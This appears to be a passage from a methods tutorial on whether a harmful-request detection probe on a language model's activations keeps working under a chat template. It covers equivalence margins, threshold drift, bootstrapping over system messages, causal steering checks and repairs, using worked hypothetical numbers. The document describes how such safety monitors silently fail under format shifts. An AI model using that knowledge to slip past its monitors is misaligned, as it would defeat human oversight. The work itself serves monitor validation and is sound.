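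An equivalence test needs a larger sample when its margin is narrower. If the gap hasn't changed at all, a margin of ±0.2 requires about 1,100 requests per class in each format for a 90% chance of passing. The researcher uses 1,200 per class in each format, with 100 under each system message.

### Fitting a fresh probe, then applying the old one

The researcher first fits a new probe on templated chats and tests it on held-out requests. Suppose it reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the same as on plain text. Before counting this as a pass, the researcher should run random directions through the same selection procedure. When Sadhu and colleagues did this for their compliance detector, choosing the best of 17 layers gave random directions an average AUROC of 0.71, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. A word-count classifier is another useful baseline. If the new probe clearly beats both, the configural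 level holds.

The researcher then applies the old probe unchanged. The intervals below treat the requests as the only source of sampling error.

| Quantity | Plain text | Chats | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 in chats | none set | reported only |
| Gap | 2.0 | 1.6 | change of −0.49 to −0.31 | ±0.2 | fail |
| Average of harmless requests | 0 | 0.8 | change of 0.73 to 0.87 | ±0.2 | fail |
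| Standard deviation, each class | 1 | 1 | ratio of 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | pass |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 18% to 22% in chats | at most 8% | fail |

The gap and the harmless average have both changed by more than their margins allow. Both intervals lie entirely outside the margins, so a larger sample would almost certainly not change the verdict. The noise is equal, but strict invariance also requires the lower levels to hold, so only configural invariance holds. Reviewers would face 2,000 false alarms a day. Recall rises from 64% to 77%, but only because harmful requests also score higher.

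With real data, the two classes may also differ in spread, as Sadhu and colleagues found for their detector.

Their results also show that an average can hide a threshold failure. They transferred directions and thresholds between 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. A researcher who tested only one or two pairs could easily have concluded that the threshold transfers.

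### Recentring without labels

The researcher could try to correct the chat scores using unlabelled chats, by subtracting the difference between the average chat score and the average plain-text score. If half the requests are harmful in both formats, the average is 1.6 for chats and 1.0 for plain text, so the correction is 0.6. After subtraction, harmless chat requests average 0.2 and harmful ones 1.8. The false-positive rate falls from 20% to 7%, which meets the limit, but recall falls from 77% to 56%.

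Recentring works here only because the share of harmful requests stayed the same. Suppose instead that the template doesn't affect the scores, but only a tenth of the chats are harmful. The average score falls from 1.0 to 0.2 because there are fewer high scores. Recentring then adds 0.8 to every score, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%.

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves a general version of this for two normally distributed classes with equal spread. If the classes start out balanced and only their proportions change, recentring always causes more errors than leaving the threshold alone, because it moves the threshold the wrong way. When harmful requests become rarer, the threshold should rise to minimise errors, but recentring in effect lowers it.

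The paper notes that statistics richer than the mean may distinguish a real shift from a change in proportions. In the worked example, adding the variance would not be enough to do this. The unlabelled chats have a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.64, and both numbers would be identical if the template had changed nothing and 80% of the chats were harmful. The scores would differ only in being skewed instead of symmetric. In that case, recentring would cut recall from 64% to 40%. Shire and Kim cite a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, which showed that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

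Averaging only over requests known to be harmless avoids the problem, because that average doesn't depend on how many other requests are harmful. Here it would rise by the full 0.8.

### Resampling the wordings

The intervals so far answer what would happen with other requests under the same 12 system messages. The claim also covers messages that customers haven't written yet. To include them, the researcher can use a two-stage bootstrap:

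1. Draw 12 system messages at random from the 12, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each message drawn, resample its harmless and harmful requests in the same way.
3. Recompute the gap, averages and error rates.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 90% of each result.

If every request appears under every message, the researcher should resample one list of requests and use it for all the messages. In either design, 12 messages give only a rough idea of how much wordings vary.

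Suppose the average score of harmless requests varies between system messages with a standard deviation of 0.3. The interval for the rise in this average then widens from 0.73–0.87 to about 0.63–0.97, which still fails the test. The wider interval would change the verdict if the observed rise were 0.1. Resampling only the requests would then give an interval of 0.03 to 0.17, a clear pass, but resampling the messages too would give −0.07 to 0.27, which is inconclusive. Using more messages would narrow this interval, but ten times as many requests would hardly do so.

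Noël found directions that barely changed between tasks but differed widely between framings, and recommends reporting the score for every framing. Here, a customer would want to know that the false-positive rate would be about 12% for a system message one standard deviation below the average and 28% for a system message one standard deviation above it.

### Running a causal check

If the company also wants to claim that the model relies on the direction, the researcher has to add the direction to the activations in both formats and compare the effects. Refusals would be an ambiguous outcome, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so the researcher measures how often the model answers "yes" when asked whether a harmless request could cause harm.

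Suppose adding the direction raises the share of "yes" answers by 40 percentage points on plain text and by 31 in chats, while a random direction of the same length raises it by 2 in each. If the researcher had required at least half the original effect, or 20 points, the direction passes, because the 90% interval in chats runs from 27 to 35 points. Passing this test doesn't make the threshold valid in chats, because the threshold depends on where the scores lie.

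A large effect can also come from a vector that disrupts the model in many ways. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes four controls: the effect should persist under irrelevant rewording, disappear on closely matched cases where it shouldn't occur, come with little damage elsewhere, and exceed what simple alternatives achieve with the same budget. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, recommends registering the prediction before generating the test data and measuring the effect at several strengths.

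Researchers seldom state what such a test assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. They ask researchers to list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. One assumption in this example is that adding the direction changes the model's judgement of harm, rather than just making the word "yes" more likely. Asking the model the opposite question, whether the request is safe, would test this.

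### The template test in Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits. In its May 2026 version, a metric passes the template test in *Criterion M2 — Invariance* if a Welch ANOVA across prompt templates gives p > 0.05. A Welch ANOVA compares the averages of several groups without assuming equal variances.

This rule treats a non-significant difference as evidence of invariance, so a smaller sample makes it easier to pass. If a researcher tests ten harmless requests in each format and observes the rise of 0.8 in the probe's scores, p is 0.09 and the probe passes, even though its false-positive rate has quadrupled. With 5,000 requests per format, a rise of 0.05 gives p = 0.01, so the probe fails, even though its false-positive rate has risen only from 5% to 5.5%.

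The test also compares only averages. If the template raised harmless scores by 0.4 and lowered harmful ones by 0.4, the average over a balanced set would stay the same. AUROC would fall to 0.80, but the ANOVA on all the scores would not detect the change.

Replacing the ANOVA with equivalence tests would fix the first problem, and running them separately for each class and for the standard deviations would fix the second. The researcher would compare each template with the original and accept the claim only if every template passes. Testing more templates therefore wouldn't make the researcher more likely to accept a false claim.

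Other parts of the framework are more useful here. They call for reporting transfer results across models alongside the results expected by chance, and they rule out claims about other architectures unless someone has tested invariance. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* describes the configural, metric and scalar levels of invariance and requires at least the metric level for comparisons between models. It also explains why a bootstrap over prompts is not enough. In its example, a circuit reproduces 87% of a model's behaviour on one template, with an interval of 75–99%, but only 61% on a paraphrase. More prompts from the first template would narrow the interval around 87%, moving its lower end further from 61%.

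As a practical substitute for full testing, the same page suggests subtracting an untrained model's score from each trained model's score. This can correct for different intercepts but not for different loadings. In the worked example, subtracting 0.8 from the chat scores brings harmless requests back to 0 but leaves harmful ones at 1.6 instead of 2.

Mechanistic Validity is meant for claims that a model component implements a computation, so applying it to probe scores extends it beyond its intended scope. The objection to p > 0.05 applies equally to circuits.

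### What to do when only some levels hold

The easiest response is to narrow the claim. With an AUROC of 0.87, the old probe may still be good enough for deciding which chats to review first. That claim needs no repair, but it doesn't cover how chats compare with plain text.

If the company needs a yes or no for each chat, it can recalibrate the threshold on known-harmless chats. Raising it to 2.445 restores the 5% false-positive rate, but recall is then 48%, compared with 64% on plain text. Even with only 100 harmless chats, the true false-positive rate would typically be within about two points of the target. Since the rate varies between system messages, the company should use chats that cover many system messages, or set a threshold for each customer.

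Rescaling the scores can't recover the lost recall, because the gap between the averages is now smaller relative to the standard deviation, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio. Subtracting 0.8 and multiplying by 1.25 returns the averages to their old values, 0 and 2, but raises the standard deviation to 1.25, so the false-positive rate at the old threshold is 9%.

The fresh probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, so a better direction exists, and realigning the activations or refitting the probe may recover the loss. Paired texts for realignment are easy to produce because only the format differs. Duan ranks the repairs by effort, starting with realignment, then score calibration, a small new classifier and finally full retraining, but never needed the later steps. If the threshold fails, recalibration may take less effort than realignment, and the company would have to recheck the false-positive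 rate after either.

Refitting the probe is the safest choice if labels are available. With the new probe and its own threshold, the company gets back to 5% false positives and 64% recall, provided the new probe's scores are also normally distributed with equal spread. However, a score of 1.4 from the new probe doesn't necessarily mean the same as 1.4 from the old one.

Changing the threshold can't fix some failures. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes from five models that separated broad sets of risky and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996–0.999. On a harder set of matched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.70–0.86. Even with thresholds chosen on labelled examples from this set, the error was 23–33%. The original directions no longer ranked the prompts well enough, and the paper doesn't establish why.

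The company should abandon the comparison if even a fresh probe fails in chats, or if the remaining levels can't support the question. For example, they can't establish whether the template makes the model treat requests as more harmful. The same requests score 0.6 higher on average in chats, but a changed intercept and gap could produce that rise. Jiang and colleagues describe a method for comparing group averages without equal intercepts. That method requires several measures of the trait with equal loadings, whereas this probe is a single measure that failed the metric level.

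### Reporting the result

The smallest passing margins below include the variation between system messages, on the assumption that a message shifts both classes equally.

| Item | Entry for this probe |
|---|---|
| Claim | in chats, the old threshold flags at most 8% of harmless requests |
| Conditions | same model, layer and token; chat template added; 12 system messages |
| Margins, set before scoring | gap ±0.2; harmless average ±0.2; standard deviation 0.9 to 1.1 times the old one |
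| Fresh probe | AUROC 0.92 in both formats |
| Frozen probe | AUROC 0.92 on plain text, 0.87 in chats |
| Smallest margins that would have passed | gap 0.49; harmless average 0.97; standard deviation 5% |
| Old threshold in chats | 20% false positives, 77% recall |
| Variation between system messages | 12% to 28% false positives within one standard deviation |
| Causal check | 31 points in chats, 40 on plain text, 2 for a random direction |
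| Highest level that holds | configural |
| Decision | refit for chats; until then, use the old probe only for ranking |
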